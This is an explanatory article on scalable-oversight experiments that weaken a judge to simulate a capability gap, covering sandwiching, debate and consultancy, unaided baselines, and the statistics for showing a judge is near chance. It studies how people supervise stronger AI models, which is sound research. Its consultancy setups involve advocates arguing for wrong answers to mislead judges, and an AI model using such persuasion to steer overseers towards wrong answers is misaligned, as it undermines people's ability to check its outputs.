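# Checking that restricting a judge really creates a capability gap in AI oversight experiments

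## What a restricted-judge experiment has to show

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Most proposed methods give the supervisor help from AI: one model criticises another's answer, two models argue opposite sides of a question, or the supervisor questions a chatbot. To test such a method, experimenters often deliberately put a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, at a disadvantage. They hide the text that a question is about, allow only a few minutes, or pick people who do not know the subject. Then they add the method and count how many answers the judge gets right.

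That count is informative only if the restriction really put the judge at a disadvantage. A judge who already knew the answers will score well with or without help, and an experimenter who never measured the judge alone will attribute the score to the help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for recording what judges believe before any argument starts. Without that record, they couldn't separate the effect of a debate from what the judge already knew.

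### Why anyone would weaken a judge

If a future system knows more about a question than every human expert, nobody will have an answer key to check whether a supervisor was right to accept its answer, so nobody can measure how often the supervisor's oversight method fails. Researchers therefore test oversight methods on questions with known answers, using a restricted judge in place of the future humans and a present-day model (or a well-informed person) in place of the system they will supervise. The results are evidence about future oversight only by analogy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still calls it unclear whether debate and similar proposals work on hard-to-supervise research tasks, which lack an answer key.

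The usual setup comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra suspected that the language model GPT-3 had learned enough from medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but did not reliably do so. She proposed to "sandwich" a model between a less capable group of people and a more capable one, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first teach a model to write short functions, then people who cannot code try to match the result by some other process. Another example does the same for translation, with people who barely know one of the two languages.

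In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned sandwiching into a protocol with three parties. The experts have all the skill and knowledge the task needs and apply them in good faith, so their evaluation is an upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone could give the model. The model has most of that knowledge too, but it does not reliably answer well, and it scores clearly below the experts when simply asked the questions. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it properly, but they lack something crucial, and alone they can neither perform the task reliably nor check the model's attempt. During the experiment, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including material the experts have already written. The experts mark the results at the end.

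Bowman and colleagues themselves dropped the live experts and scored answers against the existing key of a multiple-choice test. People who chatted with an AI assistant scored higher than the assistant did and higher than they did without help. Using an answer key is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can't show how well a good supervisor could have got the model to perform. Later experiments changed the roles further. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had non-experts steer a model towards a requirements document for a website and scored the document against a fixed statement of what the user wanted. In most runs, they instructed a second model to act as the non-expert. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ask whether debate lets a weaker judge attach a better reward label to a stronger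 model's answer, which is closer to how such a judge might be used in training.

### Hidden text, short time, missing expertise

These experiments often use debate or consultancy. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a question about a short story and two possible answers, but never showed them the full story. The advocates, who were people in the main experiment, had read it and could show the judge short verified quotations, which on average revealed at most 1.8% of the story per round. Because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story and remove the restriction, each further round slightly lowered the judge's score. Michael and colleagues describe the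 design as a variant of sandwiching, with people in the model's place. The gap between judge and advocate here is one of information, since an hour with the story would make the judge as well equipped as the advocates. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that this sort of asymmetry is "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry".

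A time limit works differently, because the judge has the text but cannot finish reading it. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories that usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

A judge can also be restricted by a lack of expertise, without hiding text or limiting time. For a second task, Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialised knowledge. Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. When the judge is a model, experimenters can apply the same restriction by choosing a weaker one, as Jiang and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B judge the arguments of larger models. Experimenters cannot remove what a person or model already knows the way they can withhold a story,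 so showing a capability gap with this restriction depends almost entirely on measurement.

Much of the work that hides the text from the judge or limits the judge's time uses one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). *QuALITY* contains 6,737 four-option questions about English texts, three quarters of them about Project Gutenberg stories, mostly science fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, including punctuation marks, so the commonly quoted "5,000 words" is a little high. The question writers read each text in full, and two groups of annotators then tested every question. In the first group, five people read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose. In the second, three or five other people read the whole text with no time limit. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed annotators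 got wrong and the untimed annotators got right.

QuALITY appeals to oversight researchers because people with little time to read the text struggle with questions that people with more time answer easily, and time with the text is the only difference between the two groups. Carro and colleagues remark that QuALITY is popular because it is suited to simulating a capability gap, even though reading comprehension is not an especially complex task.

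A HARD label can't replace a measurement of how well an experiment's own judges do unaided. The label records how five of Pang and colleagues' annotators did with four options and 45 seconds of access to the passage. Michael and colleagues used HARD questions but kept only two options, the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers most often named as the best distractor, which raised the chance level from 25% to 50%. Bowman and colleagues drew their questions at random from the whole set and allowed five minutes. Both groups of judges therefore worked under different conditions from Pang and colleagues' annotators.

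### The conditions as inequalities

For a restricted-judge experiment to bear on oversight, four numbers should fall in this order:

chance level ≤ unaided baseline < model's accuracy < expert ceiling

Ideally, the judge's unaided accuracy is close to chance, so that nearly every correct answer above that baseline must have come through the method. A higher baseline is tolerable if it is still below the model's accuracy by more than sampling error could explain. If the model is no better than the judge, the judge can gain little from its help. If the model is as good as the experts, an answer key can still grade the judge, but no expert can show what better supervision would have achieved.

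Jiang and colleagues formalize the lower part of this ordering. They assign the judge a capability κ_J and two consultants (models that advise the judge) capabilities κ_1 and κ_2, and assume that accuracy on the task rises with capability. Their weaker assumption, κ_J < max(κ_1, κ_2), means that at least one consultant is more capable than the judge. The stronger one, κ_J < min(κ_1, κ_2), means that both are. They prove that the weaker inequality must hold if no form of consultation leaves the judge worse off on average and at least one form leaves the judge strictly better off. The converse does not follow, because a judge may gain nothing from a much stronger consultant.

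All three accuracies have to come from the same questions under the same scoring. Carro and colleagues inferred that their debater model was stronger than their judges from general benchmark leaderboards, a measure they call limited. Jiang and colleagues reported accuracy on identical questions for both the unaided judges (11% to 26%) and the consultants (31% to 69%). But they kept only questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right, and in the debates the judge heard arguments for those two answers, so random guessing between them would score 50%. The unaided judges averaged 19.6% and the judges of debates 49.2%, so reducing the options to two could account for the entire rise. Random guessing does not explain the 62.1% reached by their own collaborative method. An unaided judge choosing between the same two answers would have been the fairer baseline.

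The expert ceiling also can't be compared directly with a single judge's score on two-option questions. Pang and colleagues report human accuracy of 93.5% on QuALITY and 89.1% on its HARD subset, but these figures come from majority votes of three careful readers choosing among four options.

### What an unaided baseline changes

A hypothetical experiment uses 200 two-option questions about hidden stories. People who have read the stories get 95% right. The model that plays both debaters gets 88% when given the story and asked directly. One group of restricted judges scores 80% when answering each question after a debate. A second group, equally restricted, answers without a debate.

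The 80% looks like a success, but how large a success depends on the second group. The table below shows two cases. Its last two columns are based on the assumption that judges know the answers to some share of the questions, guess the rest with 50% accuracy, and never abandon an answer they know because of a debate.

| Unaided baseline | Gain from debate | 95% interval for the gain | Answers judges already knew | Accuracy after debate on the rest |
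|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 28 points | 19 to 37 | 4% | 79% |
| 78% | 2 points | −6 to 10 | 56% | 55% |

Judges working alone scored 52%, barely better than chance. Debate raised their score by 28 points, out of the 43 points between the baseline and the ceiling. These results support the conclusion that, under this restriction, debate helped advocates who had the story convey correct answers to judges who did not. They do not show that debate would do the same for a judge who had every relevant document but could not follow the reasoning.

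With a baseline of 78%, the same 80% supports almost no conclusion about debate. Four more correct answers in 200 is well within the noise, so the researchers cannot claim that debate helped. They also cannot claim that it failed, because the judges had already settled more than half of the questions before the debate, leaving only about 88 that it could influence.

People tend to forget this second limit, and it can hide a method that works. Suppose another method reliably raises accuracy from 50% to 65% on questions the judge cannot answer. If the restriction holds and the baseline is 52%, overall accuracy rises to about 66%. The gain is 14 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 24, and the researchers report an effect. If the restriction fails and the baseline is 78%, the same method raises overall accuracy to about 85%. The gain is then under 7 points, with an interval of about −1 to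 14, and the researchers report that they found no effect. Yet the method worked equally well in both experiments on the questions the judge could not answer. Using more questions would have narrowed the interval and might have revealed the effect, but the estimated gain would still have been less than half of what it was when the restriction held.

A null result can also come from a weak debating model. If the model gets only 54% of the questions right by itself, it has few correct answers to pass on to the judge, and the judge's flat scores reflect that weakness rather than a defect of debate.

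Carro and colleagues' results include a case close to the 78% one. Their human judges, choosing between two statements, began at 41.3% accuracy and rose to 57.6% after a debate, a gain of about 16 points. Among their model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though a drop of that size could be chance (p = .068). A judge that starts at 84.85% could not gain 16 points even if it reached 100%. These two results are poor evidence on whether debate helps weak judges, because these models were not weak on these questions. The paper's wider conclusion, that weaker models gain little from debate, also draws on runs in which Carro and colleagues first induced a true or a false general belief about the topic in the model judges. This lowered the judges' average starting accuracy to about 52%, and in most settings they still showed no gain comparable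 to the human one.

The experiment needs experts to outperform the model and the model to outperform the restricted judge, and this ordering can fail in several ways. Judges may already know the answers, or the wording of the options may give them away. Judges may also search the web, exceed the time limit or ask a chatbot. The model may be no better than the judge, or the experts no better than the model. The restriction may remove a different ability from the one future supervisors will lack. Researchers who respond to a failed check by dropping judges or questions may create the gap they meant to measure.

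## Testing the restricted judge without help

To measure an unaided baseline, experimenters repeat the experiment without the help and change nothing else. Several of the easiest mistakes push the score down towards chance. Bored judges guess, and a confusing screen or an unusually hard batch of questions causes errors. Experimenters hope for a low score, so they may not look for these causes.

### Building the unaided condition

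The cleanest baseline uses the same questions as the main experiment, so that a difference in scores cannot be due to question difficulty. This is easy when the judge is a model, because a new call retains nothing from the previous one. Human judges remember questions they have seen, so the experimenters have to give each question to some judges with help and to different judges without it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on QuALITY questions with judges who could not see the story, and rotated the questions so that different judges answered the same question under different methods. The rotation could have included the no-help condition, but they ran that as a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the main human test used 47 others. The question sets may have been about equally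 hard, since accuracy after a debate stayed between 86% and 92% across the human experiments. This is weak evidence, though, because a good debate can hide differences in difficulty that would show up among judges who are guessing. If the same questions cannot be used in both conditions, the next best option is to filter one pool of questions and split it at random before anyone answers.

The unaided judges should see the same screen and instructions as the aided judges, without the help. Small details affect them more because they have little else to go on. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were notably more biased towards one answer position when they had no transcript to read, so the order of the options needs to be random or balanced. Michael and colleagues explained to every judge how the questions and answers had come about, and asked them to pick the answer that the question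 writer had marked as correct. An unaided group needs that explanation too, because a judge can use it to guess.

A time limit is harder to keep the same with and without help. Suppose a judge has five minutes with a text and then spends ten minutes reading a debate while the text stays on the screen. That judge has had ten extra minutes of access, so an unaided group that stops after five minutes is no longer a fair comparison. Hiding the text largely avoids the problem, because extra time helps little with a question about a story the judge can't see. Brief access can also leave judges with enough knowledge to ignore the help. Michael and colleagues suggest this as one reason two earlier QuALITY experiments found no benefit from debate. Judges in those experiments had 90 seconds with the passage and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters' snippets.

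Unaided judges also need an incentive to try, because on a two-option test a group that has stopped trying scores about 50%, the same as a group that tries hard and knows nothing. Equal pay does not guarantee equal effort if the debates are interesting and the bare questions are dull. A simple safeguard is to mix in a few questions that anyone can answer without help. If the unaided judges miss those, their 50% on the rest is weak evidence about the effect of the restriction.

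### A separate group or a first answer

Experimenters can ask every judge for an answer before and after the help arrives, instead of recruiting a separate unaided group. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, then chose and rated again. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing learned from one debate could carry over to the next.

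Each judge then serves as their own comparison, which removes chance differences between groups. These differences are not negligible, since with two separate groups of 200 judges, each answering one question and scoring around 50%, the standard error of the difference in scores is 5 percentage points.

First answers also show how many judges changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which two group averages cannot show. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 55.6% of the debate group were right both times and 8.6% went from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, the corresponding figures were 40.5% and 22.9%. Adding each group's two figures shows that about 64% of the debate group and 63% of the consultancy group were right at the start. Because the groups started with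 similar accuracy, the difference in how many judges kept their right answers arose during the help.

The drawback is that giving a first answer may change the second. People who have put an answer on record may defend it, in which case help changes their final answer less and the measured gain is too small. On the other hand, a judge who knows that help is coming has little reason to think hard about the first answer, which lowers the baseline and inflates the gain. The final answer also follows a second look at the question, which might improve it even without help.

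It is unclear how large these effects are in oversight experiments. People can still change an answer after committing to it. More than a third of the mainstream judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a consultancy. But we can't tell from that figure how many more would have switched if nobody had asked them beforehand. In one variant, Carro and colleagues asked about a related subtopic after the debate, so judges had no recorded answer to that exact question. Accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the difference was not significant. We can learn little about commitment from this smaller gain, because the debate had been about something else.

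Four groups of judges would separate the effects. The first group answers, gets help and answers again, while the second gets help and answers only once. The difference between their final scores measures the effect of giving a first answer. The third group answers twice with no help in between, which measures the value of a second look. The fourth answers once without help and serves as the ordinary separate baseline. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design. It needs more judges, but a small pilot could at least show whether the first answer matters much.

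If the same people judge both with and without help, the order of the conditions can affect the results. Judges improve with practice and also get tired, and both effects are greatest in an unaided block that always comes last. Feedback makes this worse. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after each debate because they wanted judges to learn from their mistakes and play as well as possible. After seeing thirty correct answers beside thirty tempting wrong ones, a judge may have learned what correct answers tend to look like, and a baseline taken on the first day would then be too low by the last. Khan and colleagues gave feedback only during training, on easy questions about magazine articles, and none on the hard story questions. That is safer if the same judges will later answer without help.

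### Judges who say they do not know

Michael and colleagues checked their restriction by asking the judge to give a probability for each of the two answers before each debate. The debaters then wrote opening statements, and after each round the judge updated the probabilities and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student.

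Judges got 84% of the questions right after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with people (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges got 78% right after debates and 80% after consultancies. There were 413 sessions, 154 of them debates between people. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the consultancies began months after the debates and the mix of participants had changed by then. After adjusting for which judge took part, the difference between human debate and human consultancy was just significant (p = 0.049).

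None of the four conditions had judges decide without an advocate, so the evidence that the restriction worked is their opening probabilities. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. This is good evidence that judges felt they did not know the answer, but weaker evidence of how many questions they would have got right if forced to choose.

If the judges were perfectly calibrated, their forced choices would be right at most 0.91 × 55% + 0.06 × 65% + 0.03 × 100%, or about 57% of the time, even if every probability lay at the far end of its range. But people can be more accurate than they think. Michael and colleagues found that judges in human debates tended to be underconfident at probabilities below 90%, though they pooled all the turns of a debate, so the finding may not hold for the opening ones.

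The scoring gave judges little reason to report a faint hunch in their opening probability, which did not count toward their score. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Even if the opening probability had counted, a judge with a 60% hunch would have gained only 0.03 points on average by stating 60% instead of 50%, too little for most people to bother.

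Under the same scoring rule, a judge who states 50% and stops at once scores exactly −1, which provides a baseline that needs no participants. Judges averaged −0.89 with human debates and −1.24 with human consultancies, and both GPT-4 conditions also fell below −1. Three of the four methods therefore beat chance on accuracy but scored worse than this baseline, partly because of the penalty for long sessions. An unaided baseline has to use the same measure as the result it supports.

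The comparison of debate with consultancy does not depend on the missing baseline, since both groups worked under the same restriction. The baseline is needed to measure how much debate improves on judging alone. Debate accuracy was 34 percentage points above chance, but would have been 27 points above a forced-choice baseline of 57%.

### Judges who have to choose

Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy without help, which stated probabilities don't show. They used the same kind of two-option question and gave "naive" judges only the question and the answers. Model judges got 48% right and human judges 60%. After debates, the figures were 76% and 88%.

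The 48% comes from the 47 questions of the human test, which the models saw with the answers in both orders. Showing both orders doubles the number of judgements without doubling the evidence, since a model that always picks option A scores exactly 50%. Counting each question once gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 63%. The models may well have been guessing, but the sample is too small to rule out a baseline as high as the human one.

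The human figure rests on 480 judgements of 24 questions, about 20 per question. Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, and paid them $35 an hour. The judges could not answer 50% and had to lean at least five points towards one answer. This rule makes even a faint hunch count as an answer, which may partly explain why people who would call themselves ignorant can still score 60%. Other possible reasons, such as clues in the wording of the answers, need separate tests.

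Whether 60% is near chance depends on the uncertainty around it. The exact binomial interval is the usual starting point. If judges get *x* of *n* answers right, the lower limit is the true accuracy at which a score of *x* or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which a score of *x* or less would:

Σ (from i = x to n) C(n, i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = 0.025

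Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.025

For 288 right out of 480, the limits are about 55% and 64%. These would put the human judges clearly above chance if the 480 answers were independent, as the formula assumes, but they were not.

### Twenty answers to one question

If one judge finds a wrong answer tempting, others probably will too. Twenty judges who fall for the same distractor do not supply twenty separate pieces of evidence about how well people can answer such questions in general. Let *m* be the number of judges per question and ρ the correlation between two judges' results on the same question. The effective number of independent answers is then

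n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the 60%, using a normal approximation for the intervals. The last column converts accuracy into a share of known answers with the formula explained below.

| Correlation ρ | Effective answers | 95% interval for accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 56% to 64% | 11% to 29% |
| 0.1 | 166 | 53% to 67% | 5% to 35% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 50% to 70% | 1% to 39% |
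| 0.3 | 72 | 49% to 71% | 0% to 43% |

A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to accuracy on individual questions varying around 60% with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is easy to imagine when some distractors are much more tempting than others. At a correlation of 0.3, the interval includes chance accuracy.

Because the debates used different questions, the baseline has to estimate the average for questions of this kind in general, and 24 questions is a small sample for that, however many people answer them. The variation between questions could be ignored only if the same 24 had also been used in the debates. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 480 judgements amount to 100 effective answers. Spreading them over 240 questions, with two judges each, would give 400.

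Judges also differ from one another, and each answers many questions. A regression with separate random effects for judges and for questions accounts for repeated answers from the same judge and to the same question. Michael and colleagues included random effects only for judges, after finding little sign that the choice of story or question determined whether the judge was right. Their judges had heard arguments, but unaided judges have only the question and its options, so their results may depend more on the question.

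### Why "not significantly above chance" is not "at chance"

Researchers often want to report that the restricted judge was at chance, but a nonsignificant difference from 50% doesn't establish this. Suppose unaided judges get 26 of 50 independent two-option questions right. That is not significantly different from 50%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 66%, so the judges might be guessing on every question, or they might know nearly a third of the answers and be guessing the rest.

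The test is also too easy to pass. With 50 questions, a score is significantly above chance in a two-sided test at the 5% level only if it reaches 33. A judge whose true accuracy is 60% would score lower than that about three times in four and be labeled "not significantly above chance". Using fewer questions makes that label even more likely, so a smaller, less informative baseline makes the restriction look more successful.

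Carro and colleagues' human judges are an example of this problem. They were 41.3% accurate before the debate and 57.61% accurate after it, which matches 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If those counts are right, the exact confidence interval for the starting accuracy runs from 31% to 52%. That range includes chance, but it also includes being wrong two-thirds of the time. Any average can also hide judges with opposite beliefs.

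An equivalence test correctly places the burden of proof on the claim that the judge is near chance, so noisy data make that claim harder to establish. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin δ within which they would call the judge's accuracy near chance. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an accuracy of 50% − δ or lower and one to reject an accuracy of 50% + δ or higher. They can say that the judge was near chance only if both tests succeed. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin.

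The sample has to be large. If the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the researchers want an 80% chance of success, they need approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / δ²

The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and the 1.282 gives each one-sided test a 10% chance of failing, so that both succeed 80% of the time. A margin of 5 points requires 857 independent answers, and a margin of 10 points requires 215. If the true accuracy is 52%, the 5-point margin requires about 1,700 answers. A researcher who only wants to rule out knowledge, and accepts scores below chance, can run the upper test alone, which requires 619 answers for a 5-point margin and 155 for a 10-point margin.

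Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60%, which fails the equivalence test with either margin. If all 480 judgements were independent, the 90% interval would be 56% to 64%, which is entirely outside the 5-point margin and partly outside the 10-point one. Correlation widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show. So it would be wrong to call these judges near chance, but if their answers were strongly correlated, it would also be overconfident to say they were certainly above it.

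More data of this kind are hard to get. Khan and colleagues found only 200 usable questions for their human experiments, because no judge could see two questions about the same story. If 20 judges had answered all 200 without help, a correlation of 0.2 would have made their 4,000 answers equivalent to about 830 independent ones, still slightly too few for the 5-point margin. Those judges would also have had no new stories left for the debates.

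### From accuracy to answers known

A raw score means different things with different numbers of options, and the guessing correction puts scores on one scale. Suppose a judge knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, and solving for *s* gives

share known = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 60% on two-option questions corresponds to knowing (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 20%, of the answers. The human judges did as well as if they had known about five of the 24 answers and flipped a coin for the others. With four options, a score of 60% would correspond to knowing 47% of the answers, and knowing 20% would give a score of 40%. The model judges' 48% on two options corresponds to −4%, which is best read as zero plus noise.

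The formula assumes that judges either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely true. A judge who is only 60% sure of each answer can also score 60% without knowing any of them outright. This matters because a good debate could improve all of that judge's answers, but it could add nothing on questions a judge already knew. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by asking judges to rate their confidence in each answer.

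Tempting distractors can instead make the formula underestimate what judges know. If judges know 20% of the answers but are right only 40% of the time on the rest, they score 52%, and the formula estimates that they know only 4%. This could happen with QuALITY, because Pang and colleagues chose the HARD questions partly because most hurried readers got them wrong. The corrected score helps interpret the baseline, but it doesn't measure knowledge directly.

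Khan and colleagues also report a "performance gap recovered", which has the same form but uses measured limits:

gap recovered = (accuracy with help − unaided baseline) / (expert accuracy − unaided baseline)

The guessing correction is a special case of the gap formula, with chance as the lower limit and 100% as the upper limit. The gap formula subtracts the unaided baseline from both the assisted score and the expert score, so an error in the baseline changes both the gain and the total gap. If the judge scores 88% with help and experts score 95%, an unaided baseline of 50% means that help recovered 84% of the gap, while a baseline of 70% means that it recovered 72%.

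### Near chance, or merely well below the model

Researchers apply one of two standards to the judge's unaided baseline, often without saying which. The strict standard requires the judge to score near chance. The weaker standard, which is enough for sandwiching, requires only that the judge score well below the model.

When the judge scores near chance without help, the result is easiest to interpret and the help has the most room to improve accuracy. Researchers can also compare several methods against chance, as Michael and colleagues did. But confirming that a judge is near chance takes a lot of work, and requiring it favours tasks that hide information from the judge, because people who merely lack expertise usually still know something about the subject. Most real supervisors would too.

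If the restricted judge scores above chance but well below the model, researchers can still show that a method helps, as long as they measure the judge's baseline accuracy and subtract it. However, they can't tell as clearly where the correct answers came from, and the method has less room to improve on the baseline. If the model is right 88% of the time and researchers want to be able to see a gain of 15 points, the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval should be below 73%.

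Khan and colleagues' human baseline easily meets the weaker standard. A model judge with access to the full story reached 92.5%, more than 20 points above the most pessimistic upper limit in the table, and human judges with debates reached 88%. If the true baseline were 71% instead of 60%, debate would still have added 17 points. The evidence that debate helped these judges is therefore fairly secure, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

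Some evidence also supports using the weaker standard to predict when debate will work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy on code and logic problems, using a critic that attacks a proposed answer before a weaker judge. Debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, debate had no effect, and judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. On these tasks, the judge's unaided ability mattered relative to the critic's, so debate could still help when the judge's baseline was well above chance.

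## Placing the model between the restricted judge and the expert

Besides a low score from the unaided judge, the check requires the model to score above the judge and the experts to score above the model. Both the model's score and the experts' score depend on choices unrelated to the judge. A model usually does better with worked examples and room to reason than with the question alone, and a committee of experts usually does better than one expert. The same people and the same model can therefore pass or fail the check, depending on which scores the researchers compare.

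### Two tasks, several comparisons

Bowman and colleagues published enough scores from their 2022 experiment to allow several comparisons. Their model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant they had trained on human feedback to be helpful. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. They gave five of them MMLU exam questions and the other five QuALITY questions with a limit of five minutes each. The results cover four people per task because the researchers removed one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help.

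Each person answered 100 randomly chosen questions while chatting with the assistant, then a different 100 with no assistant, web search or other outside help. When they had the assistant, they could ask it anything and restart the conversation whenever they distrusted it. The assistant had the QuALITY story from the start, but people had to give it the question themselves. The five minutes covered both reading and chatting.

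People saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues point out that everyone finished the aided questions first, so anything people learned from this feedback would have raised the unaided baseline and made the gain from aid look smaller. Fatigue would have had the opposite effect, and the design can't separate the two.

The model also answered alone, on the full validation sets. In the simplest version, it saw the question and its four options, and the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. On MMLU, they also tried showing it five solved questions first. In the most elaborate version, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained to predict human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model answered based on that attempt. On MMLU, this version also included the five solved questions.

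All results in the table are percentages. The majority votes give more weight to confident answers. Calibration error is the average distance between how confident people or models were and how often they were right, so lower is better.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided individuals | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Unaided majority vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
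| Model, question only | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| Individuals with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| Majority vote with the model | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

On MMLU, the plain model ties with unaided individuals at 57.2%. With the best prompting method, it scores 65.6%, about the same as the unaided majority vote at 66.0%. The model leads only when it is given solved examples and compared with unaided individuals, by 4.7 points with the examples alone and by 8.4 points with the best prompting method.

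That last comparison can be defended. A judge in an oversight experiment usually works alone, and a judge who can chat with the model can ask it to reason step by step, so the model's best score is a better guide to what it could contribute. But using 20 attempts and a selector is much like using a committee, so it seems unfair to compare the result with the scores of people who didn't have one.

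The aided score of 75.4% doesn't show whether the model was stronger. Two parties with equal scores can help each other if they fail on different questions. If a person and a model are each right 57.2% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on about 82% of questions. A person who can tell when to trust the model could then reach 75% even if the model were no more accurate overall than the person. The result is useful for understanding teamwork, but it is weak evidence about supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor.

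On QuALITY, the gap remains in both comparisons. The plain model beats unaided individuals by 10.6 points, and the model with the best prompting beats their majority vote by 16.9 points. Voting raised human scores by 8.8 points on MMLU but only 1.4 on QuALITY, probably because the people answering MMLU questions knew different subjects and could pool their knowledge, while nobody had time to read the QuALITY stories.

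These comparisons are less precise than scores reported to one decimal place would imply. A majority vote produces one answer per question, so the 66.0% on MMLU is 66 right out of 100, with an exact 95% interval of about 56% to 75%. Despite the tie, either the vote or the model could be several points ahead. On QuALITY, the interval for the vote is about 40% to 60%, which excludes the best prompting score but just includes the plain model's 59.2%. Scoring the model on the same 100 questions that the unaided people answered would have removed one source of noise with no extra work.

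The calibration errors suggest a different weakness, because non-experts in a sandwiching experiment should reach justified confidence as well as correct answers. With the assistant, people's average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error doubled. When the aided majority vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

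### Borrowed expert ceilings

Neither expert score in the table comes from the questions that Bowman and colleagues used in their experiment. The 90% for MMLU is what the exam's creators, Hendrycks and colleagues, hypothesised a committee of experts would score, not a measured result. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human results to use.

The 93.5% ceiling for QuALITY is the measured score of three-reader majority votes, which Pang and colleagues collected on 367 questions about 20 randomly chosen passages. The answer key also came from a majority vote of careful readers, and Pang and colleagues had already discarded questions that most readers found ambiguous or on which no answer won a majority. The ceiling therefore measures how well one group of careful readers agrees with another. That is a sensible standard for reading comprehension, where the "expert" is anyone with enough time,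 but a single careful reader would probably score lower.

Khan and colleagues measured an upper limit for their model judges by giving a model the full story, but they did not run an equivalent test with people. For human judges, they used Pang and colleagues' figure of 89.1% accuracy on HARD questions. They expected this to be too low for their own questions, because they had kept only those that every untimed reader answered correctly. Their questions also had two options instead of four. Correcting for guessing converts 89.1% on four options to about 93% on two, before any adjustment for the filtering. This conversion is rough because the 89.1% comes from a majority vote and careful readers who make mistakes are rarely guessing at random.

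Taking the expert score from another study saves money and does little harm if the experts are far ahead of the model. If the model is within a few points of that score, whether the experts still rank above it can depend on the number of answer options and on whether the score came from one expert or three. The experts then need to answer the same questions as the judges, in the same format, and individually if the judges work individually.

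Even then, experts working alone may be the wrong comparison. Sandwiching measures how well non-experts can supervise a model, so the natural upper limit is what experts achieve when they supervise the same model. Zhou and colleagues define the aim as making the result of non-expert supervision approach that of expert supervision. An expert with a good assistant may well beat both the expert and the assistant alone, which would make the published 90% and 93.5% too low as limits on supervision. Having experts supervise the model means paying them for every question, which the answer key was supposed to avoid.

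### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered, the judge's gain as a share of the distance from the unaided baseline to the ceiling, puts results from different tasks on one scale. For Bowman and colleagues' individuals, it comes to

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8 ≈ 55%

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9 ≈ 63%

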